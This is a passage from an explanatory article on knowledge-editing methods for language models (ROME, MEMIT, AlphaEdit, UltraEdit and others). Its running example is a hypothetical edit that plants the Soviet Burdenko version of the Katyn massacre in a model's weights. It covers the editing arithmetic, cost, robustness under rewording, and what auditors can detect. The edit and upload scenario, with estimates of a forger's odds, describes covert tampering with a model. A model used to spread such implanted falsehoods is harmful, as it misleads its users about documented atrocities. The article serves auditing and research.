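# Editing Historical Facts in Language Models: Durability, Detection and Likely Targets

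## What it means to edit a historical fact in a language model

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing what a trained language model outputs about chosen facts without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it to update old facts and correct errors, because retraining a large model to fix one of them costs far too much. The new fact does not have to be true. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used three of these techniques to plant false claims, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", in five open models. The same operation could give a model a false account of a massacre or a famine. History is a difficult target, though, because an event's dates, places and documents all bear on one another, and changing one usually makes it inconsistent with the rest.

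### How a model answers a question about the past

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits the text it receives into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that multiply them by large tables of numbers called weights. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights come from training, in which a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts them to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The weights stay the same after training ends.

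When asked who carried out a certain massacre, a language model gives the name that its weights make most probable, which tends to be the one its training text gave most often. The model doesn't look up an entry for the event, and its weights contain no sentence that a person could read. Researchers therefore define a stored fact by the model's behaviour. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) counts a fact as stored if the model correctly completes a prompt that leaves it out. For example, a model trained while Biden was in office would complete "The president of USA is" with "Biden".

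The usual notation for such a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. *See the Unseen* (2024) uses the example (Leo Messi, plays sport, soccer). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example changing soccer to basketball. In symbols, (s, r, o) becomes (s, r, o′).

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts editing methods into three families. Memory-based methods keep the new fact in a store outside the original weights, which the model uses when a question is relevant. Meta-learning methods train a second, smaller network to predict which weight changes will produce the new answer. Locate-and-edit methods find the weights that encode the fact and alter them directly. ROME, the best-known locate-and-edit method, rewrites a single matrix in a single layer and needs only one statement of the new fact. A localized edit is a change like this,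 confined to one or a few weight matrices.

Chen and colleagues use "editing" broadly enough to include in-context editing, which puts the new claim before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the claim is removed, the model gives its old answer again.

### The Katyn massacre, in two versions

Katyn is a good test case because the true account survives in the killers' own files and the false one in an official Soviet report.

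After the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland in September 1939, it held thousands of Polish officers and policemen in three camps. On 5 March 1940 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, ordered the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, to shoot them and thousands of people held in prisons in western Ukraine and Belorussia. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), dated the killings to April and May 1940. It also reproduced a secret 1959 note in which the head of the KGB, the NKVD's successor, put the total at 21,857 people, including 4,421 in the Katyn Forest near Smolensk. Because "Katyn" can mean either the forest or the whole operation, both numbers are correct answers to "How many people died at Katyn?"

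German troops later occupied the area and found the graves. Berlin radio announced the discovery on 13 April 1943, and two days later Moscow blamed the Germans. Wasilewski (2020) describes in *The Katyn lie* how Soviet officials then fabricated evidence. After the Red Army retook Smolensk that September, security officers spent about three months preparing the site. They sealed it off, coached and threatened witnesses, and put forged papers beside the bodies. The papers were dated from late 1940 to mid-1941, so that men shot in spring 1940 would seem to have been alive a year later.

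The public inquiry came only afterwards. The Soviet Special Commission (1944), which historians usually call the Burdenko Commission after its chairman, the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko, signed its findings within two weeks of its appointment. It concluded that a German unit, "Staff 537 of the Construction Battalion", had shot the prisoners in the autumn of 1941 and that the graves held 11,000 bodies, although its forensic experts had examined 925. A Soviet prosecutor repeated the charge at Nuremberg in 1946, but the tribunal's judgment did not mention Katyn.

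Moscow kept to this story until 13 April 1990, when Mikhail Gorbachev handed documents on the massacre to the Polish president and the Soviet news agency named the NKVD's chief, Lavrentiy Beria, among those directly responsible. In October 1992 Boris Yeltsin disclosed that Stalin and the Politburo had given the order. But in April 2026 a society headed by an adviser to Vladimir Putin opened an exhibition on Polish hostility to Russia at the Katyn memorial (Lezon, 2026, *Moscow sparks outrage with 'Polish Russophobia' show at Katyn massacre site*). The organisers say that "a German trace is evident" in the killings, according to Notes from Poland's *Russia installs exhibition on Polish Russophobia outside Katyn cemetery* (2026).

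Written as triples, the Soviet version replaces at least three objects:

| Subject | Relation | Documented object | Object in the 1944 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katyn massacre | carried out by | NKVD | German army |
| Katyn massacre | took place in | spring 1940 | autumn 1941 |
| Katyn Forest graves | number of victims | 4,421 | 11,000 |

The edit in the first row is the one a forger cares about, but it conflicts with the date of the shootings. A model with only that edit would have German soldiers shooting prisoners near Smolensk in April 1940, deep inside Soviet territory and fourteen months before Germany invaded in June 1941. Changing the date requires a separate edit, with its own subject, relation and object.

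The Soviet authorities changed their account of the date. Moscow first put the shootings in the summer of 1941. The security officers' internal summary put them in late August and September, and the official version then settled on "the autumn of 1941", which was vaguer and so easier to defend. Anyone checking a model for the Soviet story should expect to find versions with different dates.

### Measuring an edit

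Three measures have become standard, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still uses them to define success. Here, f denotes the original model and f′ the edited one.

Reliability is how often f′ gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. If the editor used "Who carried out the Katyn massacre?", the test is whether f′ now answers "the German army".

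Generalization is how often f′ gives the new answer when someone rewords the question, for example as "Whose forces shot the Polish officers buried near Smolensk?" A model can pass the first test and fail this one, in which case the edit works only for certain wordings and the model still gives the old answer to others.

Locality measures how far answers to unrelated questions stay unchanged. An edit passes the test on such a question q if f′(q) = f(q), even if that answer is false. If the original model was wrong about the Battle of Hastings, the edited model must give the same wrong answer. Some papers call these three measures efficacy, generality and specificity.

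The results mean little without a score from before the edit, since a model may already give the false answer occasionally. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, ROME raised the share of false answers from 1% to 90% on the standard questions and from 10% to 70% on reworded ones. These were everyday falsehoods like the one about vaccines, and none concerned an extensively documented event, so the figures are at best a loose guide to how well an edit about Katyn would work.

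Locality has a drawback when the edited subject is an event. *UniEdit* (2025), a test suite for editing methods, checks, among other things, whether every other fact about the subject stays the same. By that standard, a perfect edit of the perpetrator of Katyn leaves the date at spring 1940, so the method gets full marks for producing an impossible story. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fourth measure, portability, which is whether the model also reasons correctly about what follows from the new fact. The facts that would have to change along with the edited one are its ripple effects, which the forged papers in the Katyn graves were an attempt to supply.

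### Other ways to get a false answer

A false answer about Katyn is no proof of an edit, because there are at least four other ways to produce one.

- An operator can put an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a chat service places ahead of the user's question, and the weights stay as they were.
- A filter, which is a separate program, can block or rewrite the answer after the model has produced it.
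- Suppression trains the model to withhold or deny something that it still has stored.
- Someone can plant false pages where the model will learn from them in training or find them when it searches the web.

Instructions are easy to write, and models tend to follow them. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one. They tested five mid-sized models on these events in eleven formats, from a plain question to a museum label. With neutral wording, between 11% and 32% of the answers failed to match the factual account, depending on the model. When the request asked for the revisionist version, 81% to 97% failed to match it. Those instructions came openly from the user, and a model that writes propaganda on request has not yet deceived anyone. But an operator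 who hides a similar instruction in the system prompt may well get similar compliance, and readers would not know that the model had been told to give the revisionist version.

An edit, unlike an instruction or a filter, puts the falsehood in the model's weights. Every copy of the edited model therefore contains it, and there is no line of text for an investigator to find or an operator to delete. Pages planted in training data can also put a falsehood in the weights, but whoever plants them has to wait for a developer to train on them and has much less control over what the model learns.

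### When a changed account is a false one

Much of a historian's work is revising accounts of the past. In state revision, by contrast, a government alters the public record of the past for political ends. The Burdenko report is a fairly clear case, since the officials behind it forged the evidence and kept the real files sealed.

We can't draw the line by motive alone. Gorbachev surely had political reasons for his admission in 1990, as did Yeltsin for his disclosures two years later. Their account stands because the documents support it and other people could examine them. It is better to ask whether new evidence prompted the change in the account and whether outsiders can check that evidence.

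Honest updates are hard to tell from state revision when the fact is a death toll. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, a state body, estimates that about 150,000 Polish citizens died under Soviet rule during the Second World War, while older estimates ran as high as 500,000. The lower figure is probably not a whitewash, because it does not help the Polish state's case against Moscow and historians can dispute it publicly, as some dispute the institute's similarly reduced count of deportees. A model whose answer moved from 500,000 to 150,000 might therefore have been updated honestly, but no honest update could change its answer for who carried out the Katyn massacre from the NKVD to the German army. An audit for state revision does best to start from facts like responsibility for Katyn, where the documents support only one answer, and to treat contested numbers as weak evidence either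 way.

### What an auditor has to work with

How much someone can find out about a suspected edit to a model's historical facts depends first on which of three levels of access they have.

The best-placed auditor has both the model's weights and a reference model, which is a trusted earlier or original copy to compare them with. Youssef and colleagues point out that anyone can download a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face, alter it and upload the result, sometimes under a name close to the original's, and that nobody verifies the uploader's description of the changes. The original is often still there to download, so an auditor can use it as the reference model. Of the three auditors, only the one with a reference model can measure locality, since the test needs answers from both f and f′.

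An auditor at the second level has the weights but nothing to compare them with, as when a company or ministry releases a model it trained itself and never publishes an earlier version. The auditor cannot detect a localized edit from the file's size or the model's speed, because the edit adds no weights and does not slow the model down.

Both of these auditors can carry out a weight-level audit, a search for edits that uses the model's weights or the internal activity they produce as the model runs. Finding an edit would not reveal its purpose, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate problem because the same method can produce both malicious edits and routine corrections.

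At the third level, the auditor can see only the model's answers, as can nearly everyone who uses a commercial chat service. The auditor can still run a behavioural audit by asking questions, rewording them, and looking for answers that conflict with the documents or with each other. If the service blames the German army for the Katyn massacre, the answer is false, but the auditor cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from an edit, a hidden instruction or a planted web page.

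## How a localized edit changes one fact in the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which edits a single matrix, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They built it to test an idea about where language models store facts, and they describe it as a tool for understanding models, not a practical way to maintain them. But most localized edits published since then use some version of its arithmetic, which shows which questions about Katyn an edit would affect.

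### Tracing a fact through the model

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 480 hidden states.

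Researchers use causal tracing to find which of a model's internal activations an answer depends on. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
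3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back a single hidden state from the clean run and let the model carry on from there.

If "Seattle" becomes more probable in the third run, the restored state carries information that the answer depends on. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. States near the end of the computation also mattered, as expected, but the effect in the middle layers was new. That effect came mostly from the feed-forward parts. Restoring ten of their outputs in a row at that token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

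Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts. On this account, when a model reaches the last token of "Katyn massacre", those layers add information about the event from the weights to the hidden state, and attention later carries it to the position where the model produces its answer. The last token matters because these models read from left to right and don't have the whole name until that point.

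### A matrix as a memory

The feed-forward part of a layer contains two matrices. The first expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, the key k. The second, W, multiplies the key to give the value v, which the layer adds back to the hidden state:

v = Wk

Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that holds many key-value pairs. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys for everything the layer has stored, and the columns of V the matching values. They assume that the trained W brings WK as close as possible to V. The same weights serve every subject, so changing them for one key can alter the output for others.

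### The three steps of a ROME edit

Suppose the edit is to make a model complete "The Katyn massacre was carried out by" with "the German army".

The editor first finds the key by running text ending in "Katyn massacre" through the model and recording the input to W at the last token, in a chosen layer (the 18th in GPT-2 XL). The words before the name alter this input slightly, so the editor averages it over a few dozen short random openings. The model has not yet processed "was carried out by", so the key represents the massacre in general without specifying who did it.

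The new value therefore has to encode both the relation and the new object. To find it, the editor searches, in up to 20 small steps and without changing the weights, for the output v that makes "the German army" most probable when v replaces the layer's normal output. Because v could also change what kind of thing the model treats the subject as, a second term in the search penalizes any change in how the model completes "The Katyn massacre is a". The penalty does not always prevent this. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a video game, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

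The last step inserts the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- W is the old matrix and W′ the new one.
- k is the key, written as a column. The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row.
- v is the new value and Wk the old one, so v − Wk is the change that the edit needs.
- C is KKᵀ, a table of which numbers in a key tend to be large together in ordinary text. Nobody has the full K, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model produced on Wikipedia articles. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
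- kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number that gives the change the right size.

The formula comes from minimizing the squared error between W′K and V, subject to W′k = v. Setting the derivative to zero gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

The update is a single column, v − Wk, multiplied by a single row. It has rank one because every column of the product is a multiple of v − Wk. In GPT-2 XL, W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about ten million weights. The edit can change all of them, but the 8,000 numbers in the column and row describe the change completely. For any input, the edit shifts the layer's output only along the direction v − Wk, by an amount that depends on how closely the input's key resembles k.

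### The Katyn edit in simple numbers

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if C is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every key has length one. Then C drops out and the update is W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ. For another prompt with key q,

W′q = Wq + c(v − Wk)

where c = kᵀq is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. The prompt receives c times the change.

Suppose the full change to the output is 10 units long, and the model's answer switches from the NKVD to the German army once the output has moved 6 units. These figures and the cosines below are illustrative.

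| Prompt | Cosine with k | Shift | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Katyn massacre was carried out by | 1.00 | 10 | German army |
| Who was responsible for the Katyn massacre? | 0.95 | 9.5 | German army |
| Whose forces shot the Polish officers buried near Smolensk? | 0.30 | 3 | NKVD |
| Who won the Battle of Hastings? | 0.10 | 1 | unchanged |

The model still gives the true answer to the third prompt because the prompt never names Katyn, so the model reaches the event through a different key. Meng and colleagues found the same limit when a prompt reverses the edited fact. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. The Hastings result moves by one unit, which is harmless after one edit, but such shifts could do harm after several thousand.

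Measured cosines look fairly similar. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights. For one subject, the keys from a statement, a question and an instruction had cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 with each other. Keys for different subjects had a cosine of about 0.04, so an unrelated prompt should move even less than in the table.

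In a real model C is far from the identity, and this matters more. The share of the change that a prompt receives becomes qᵀC⁻¹k / kᵀC⁻¹k. The inverse steers the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily, which protects other facts, but it also magnifies small differences in directions that text rarely uses. Suppose keys have two numbers and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25. Let the Katyn key be (0.8, 0.6) and the reworded question's key be (0.95, 0.31), which still gives a cosine of about 0.95. Then kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.6 and qᵀC⁻¹k is 0.934, so the rewording receives 58% of the change instead of 95%. That is 5.8 units, slightly too few to flip the answer.

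Liu and colleagues call this the covariance trap. They argue that editors could drop C because different subjects barely overlap. That may be true of subjects picked at random, but two massacres by the same police force probably overlap more.

Liu and colleagues focus mainly on several edits to one subject, which the Soviet version of Katyn requires. The perpetrator and the date both belong to "Katyn massacre", so both edits have the same key, and one key cannot produce two different values. The usual remedy is to find a single v that gives both new answers, but such a v is fragile. Liu and colleagues added random noise to v and measured how much they could add before the answer failed. The limit was about 92.9 for an isolated edit and 23.3 for several edits to one subject. Rephrasing the request as a question or an instruction shifted the layer's output by 26.1 on average, which exceeds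 the second limit. A model with both Katyn edits might therefore give the new answers when completing the editor's sentences but not when someone asks a question.

### Many edits at once

ROME was not designed for bulk editing. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used it to make 1,000 edits to each of three models in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*. Afterwards, the new object was the top answer in at most 1% of cases.

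MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for a whole batch together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the matrix to add to W, the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the changes needed in W's outputs for those keys. C₀ is ROME's C times a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect what the layer already stores. ROME fits its one new pair exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise between fitting the new pairs and preserving the old ones.

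MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce for each fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After a batch of 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the editing questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before. When ROME made the same edits one after another, the two figures were 21.0% and 0.9%.

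An edit can be too weak to insert a fact or so strong that it damages the model. Baghel and colleagues found that one pass of MEMIT inserted 79% of 1,000 false facts into GPT-2 XL, and that four passes raised the figure to 99.7%. On Llama 2 7B, however, a second pass wrecked the model and the figure fell from 92% to 14%. Edits also spread to related facts. Changing the iPad's producer to Honda, for example, also changes the iPhone's. Similarly, an edit that attributes the Katyn massacre to the German army could lead the model to attribute other NKVD shootings to it as well.

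AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to protect old facts by geometry. The editor collects keys for 100,000 triples from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and works out which directions those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then strips every other direction out of the update, so that ΔP K₀ = 0 and therefore

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If the preserved keys in the two-number example used only the first number, a permitted edit would respond only to the second, so the preserved facts would not change however large the edit. Another term in the optimization protects earlier edits from later ones.

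In practice no direction is completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats any direction below a small threshold as free. It also protects only facts that resemble the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the locality score on closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which reflects these limits.

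Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same scores. They also read what the edited models wrote, and much of it was incoherent. They could not establish whether the edits or a fault in the released code caused this. Either way, the scores measure only whether one name has become more probable than another, and someone spreading a false history also needs the model to write readable paragraphs.

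AlphaEdit does not work on every model design. It barely changed Phi-3's answers: the new object ranked above the old one 46.4% of the time before editing and 48.9% after. On Gemma 2, the figure after editing was only 45.3%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma 2 fails because it rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state, which breaks the simple addition that the formula relies on.

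### Learned editors and add-on memories

MEND is a meta-learning method, so a second network computes the edit instead of the formula. Its input is the gradient from training on one example, which gives the direction in which to nudge each weight. Each edit to GPT-2 XL took around a tenth of a second, but training the second network first took hours or days. In *UltraEdit*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out another weakness: the second network stays fixed while each edit changes the model it was trained for.

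Other methods leave the original weights alone. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) classes GRACE as an external memory and WISE as a method that adds parameters. In Gu and colleagues' tests, WISE did relatively little damage to a model's general abilities, but after 20,000 WISE edits, Llama 3 8B produced the new answer only 41% of the time. LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieves relevant facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the old answer as the model generates text. These methods have a drawback for anyone who wants to pass off a doctored model as the original, because the extra parts must be distributed with it.

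### What an edit costs

A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. Estimating C takes longer, but the editor does it once and reuses the result. For Llama 3 8B, *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.02 seconds per edit with AlphaEdit, 1.12 with MEND, 0.07 with UltraEdit and 0.10 with the paper's own method, StableEdit. With AlphaEdit, the slowest of the four, the three changes in the Soviet version of Katyn would take less than 20 seconds. UltraEdit can edit a seven-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

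UltraEdit is fast because it skips the search for v. It takes the hidden state and the gradient at the answer, rescales both by running averages over all the edits so far, and solves for the update in one step. StableEdit refines the same idea. The rescaling makes long runs possible. When Ma and colleagues removed it from StableEdit, success after 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B fell from 79% to 39%, the same as the unedited model's score.

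The table gives the share of editing questions that received the new answer. The test sets differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Method | Edits | Model | New answer | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1,000 | Llama 2 7B | 0% | Baghel and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 10,000 in one batch | GPT-J 6B | 96.7% | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 20,000 in batches of 100 | Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | Ma and colleagues |
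| AlphaEdit | 20,000 in batches of 100 | Llama 3 8B | 86.1% | Ma and colleagues |
| StableEdit | 500,000 | Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| UltraEdit | 2,000,000 | Llama 3 8B | 83.5% | Gu and colleagues |

It is unclear how many edits AlphaEdit can make before it fails. Its score of 86.1% comes from one test set, and on another it scored 4.5% after the same number of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that existing methods begin to decline seriously at about 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan likewise found that AlphaEdit's score on Llama 3 8B had dropped to 49% by 5,000 edits. Their test checks which of two names the model gives a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%. On GPT-J, however, the score fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and was back at 98% by 10,000, and they don't know whether that recovery is real.

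Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) is a serious alternative to specialized editing methods. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that earlier comparisons had trained on each edit until the model learned it and then moved on, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. When they instead cycled repeatedly through all the edits, success on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. A version that tunes one chosen part of the model sustained 100,000 edits and also worked on a model with 72 billion weights.

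That is the largest model in these studies. Gu and colleagues edited models with 14 and 27 billion weights, the MEMIT paper edited one with 20 billion, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* checked its results on models with 13 and 14 billion. All of these models are open. Someone who wanted to edit a closed commercial model would first need access to its weights, which in practice means working for the company or breaking in.

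Neither cost nor capacity is much of an obstacle for a forger who wants to rewrite the account of one massacre. Capacity would matter to someone rewriting a whole period, who might need thousands of edits. The large test sets are a poor guide to how well that would work, because they consist mostly of unrelated facts.

### Does causal tracing show where a fact is?

The best evidence that causal tracing locates where a fact is stored comes from editing. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, and edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly the location tracing had identified. This agreement is some evidence because editing and tracing are different procedures.

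The tracing experiments restored the feed-forward outputs of ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, yet ROME edits only one layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The subject's last token isn't always decisive. For "Mitsubishi Electric" the model relied on "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" on "Windows".

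Yang and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B at 160 locations, with five choices of component in each of 32 layers, and did the same for two other models. Edits at nearly every location, including the attention components, succeeded almost perfectly on the editing question. In Llama 3 8B they preferred a feed-forward matrix in layer 22, far from the early layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success in one place is no evidence that the original fact was there. The answer passes through every layer, so a change at any of them can redirect it.

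Generalization did vary by location, though, peaking at around layers 3 to 8 in all three models. That is close to the range tracing identified in GPT-J, so tracing may well show where a model looks up a subject by name. But tracing does not show that the fact is stored only there. ROME leaves every other matrix unchanged, so anything the others hold about the NKVD and Katyn remains in the model after the edit.

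## Whether a false fact survives rewording

Someone who edits a model to give a false account of the Katyn massacre cannot control how other people will ask about it. One person may use the same sentence as the editor, while another may ask whether the NKVD did it or first paste in a paragraph from an encyclopedia. Researchers have at least four tests of whether an edit holds up, and an edit can pass one and fail another.

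| Test | Example for Katyn | The edit passes if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | "Who was responsible for the Katyn massacre?" | names the German army |
| Free answer | The same question, with no limit on the reply | names the German army and doesn't go on to spoil the answer |
| Negation or true/false | "The Katyn massacre was not carried out by", or "True or false: the German army carried out the Katyn massacre" | names someone else, or answers "true" |
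| Challenge | "Did the NKVD carry out the Katyn massacre? The Katyn massacre was carried out by" | still names the German army |

### The early scores

By the measure researchers first used, false facts almost always survive rewording. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to Llama 3 8B. Edits made with ROME passed on 95% to 99% of reworded prompts, and edits made with MEMIT passed on 94% to 100%. The prompts came from CounterFact, a test set published with ROME that replaces true facts with false ones. One of its edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English.

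But an edit succeeds on this measure whenever the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Suppose that after the Katyn edit a model gives "the German army" a probability of 2%, "the NKVD" 1% and "unknown persons" 40%. The edit counts as a success, although the model would almost never output "the German army".

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored the same edits both ways. After AlphaEdit edited Qwen2.5 7B with facts from the WikiCounterfact dataset, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 86.7% of cases, but the model produced it in only 42.0%. The gap was smaller for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact, where the two figures were 99.4% and 95.6%. Some newer papers, such as *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), have a stricter rule, under which an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the most probable of all.

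### When the model writes its own answer

Even the stricter rule leaves out most of what happens when a person uses a chatbot. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions drawn from three widely used question-answering collections. A typical question, "To whom was Grete Stern married?", is reworded as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, let the model answer freely, and had another language model judge whether the answer was right.

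Earlier evaluations had put success at about 96%. With free answers, the average for six editing methods on Llama 2 7B was 38.5%.

The methods in that average ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning, with ROME at 58.5%. ROME did better on Llama 3 8B, where the edited model gave the new answer to 69.1% of the editing questions and 57.0% of the rewordings. On the older test, the same edits scored 98.7% and 86.5%.

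Much of the difference comes from two practices in the older tests. One is teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step. Suppose the target is "the German army" and each word is one token. The test checks whether the model predicts "the", then supplies "the" and checks for "German", then supplies "the German" and checks for "army". A model that would have written "the Soviet secret police" can still get two tokens out of three, because the test replaces its wrong second token with "German" before checking the third. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own wrong token, which affects everything that follows. For this reason, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free answering one of its core tests.

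The other habit is truncation, which means cutting off the model's output at the length of the target answer and ignoring the rest. Edited models often keep writing past that point. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly said that April Fools' Day ends on April 1st, then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". A truncated test on Katyn would give the same score to "the German army" and "the German army, according to a Soviet forgery".

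Yang and colleagues measured each habit's effect on Llama 3 8B with a sample of 3,000 questions. Their results for ROME can be arranged in steps, each keeping the changes from the steps before it.

| Change to the test | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| None (the older test) | 98.5% |
| Put ordinary task instructions before the question | 93.0% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% |
| Judge the whole answer instead of counting matching tokens | 78.3% |
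| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

The final score is lower than the 69.1% on the full set, so the change in score at each step is more informative than the absolute scores. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered the score more than the other three changes combined. Some of these failures might matter less to a forger than others. An answer that repeats "the German army" five times conveys the false claim, but it also looks broken, which gives readers reason to distrust the model.

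These scores are for single edits. After 1,000 sequential edits with ROME or MEMIT, models gave the new answer in at most 0.2% of free-form responses.

### Correcting an error and planting a falsehood

In QAEdit, Yang and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, and the edit supplied the right answer. A historical forgery, such as a lie about Katyn, has to replace a correct answer that the model already gives.

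CounterFact is closer to a forger's task because its edits contradict true facts. Yang and colleagues ran it through the same free-answer test. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's false answer appeared in reply to 87.7% of the editing questions but only 49.1% of the rewordings. For MEMIT the figures were 88.2% and 55.7%. The falsehoods succeeded more often than QAEdit's corrections on the exact wording, but their success rate fell further on rewordings, perhaps because a reworded prompt reaches the edited layer with a slightly different key. These are probably the most useful figures for estimating a forger's chances with a single edit, and they suggest about even odds on a reworded question.

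Meng and colleagues warned in the MEMIT paper that a malicious actor might use the method to insert false information. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two kinds of claim. One contradicts common knowledge, like the claim about microchips in vaccines. The other is an obscure technical claim from medicine, biology, chemistry, geology or physics, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". The table averages ROME's results over the five models they tested.

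| Question | Common claims | Obscure claims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 65% |
| Reworded | 49% | 48% |
| Related, often with another name for the subject | 50% | 16% |

Before editing, the models gave the false answer to about 7% of the reworded questions on common claims, so editing accounts for most of the 49%.

A well-known truth resisted editing no better than an obscure one. Rewording weakened the false claim that vaccines contain microchips about as much as the false claim about what osteoblasts do, although the models had accurate information about the first subject and little about the second. However, the microchip story circulates widely online, so it was surely in the models' training data. The Soviet version of Katyn will also have been there, if only in books and articles that debunk it, and that may make "the German army" easier to plant than a culprit nobody has ever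 accused.

The last row of the table matters for events with several names. One of Chen and colleagues' questions replaces "vaccines" with "immunizations". Most edits to the obscure claims failed on questions of this type. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *SAKE* with well-known people and places. ROME's edits to Llama 2 7B carried over to another name for the subject 48% of the time.

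### Negation and true-or-false questions

If an edit has really taught a model the false fact that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues used negated prompts like this to test nine localized editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They made 2,000 edits from each of four test sets to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also asked the models whether a statement of each edited fact was true or false.

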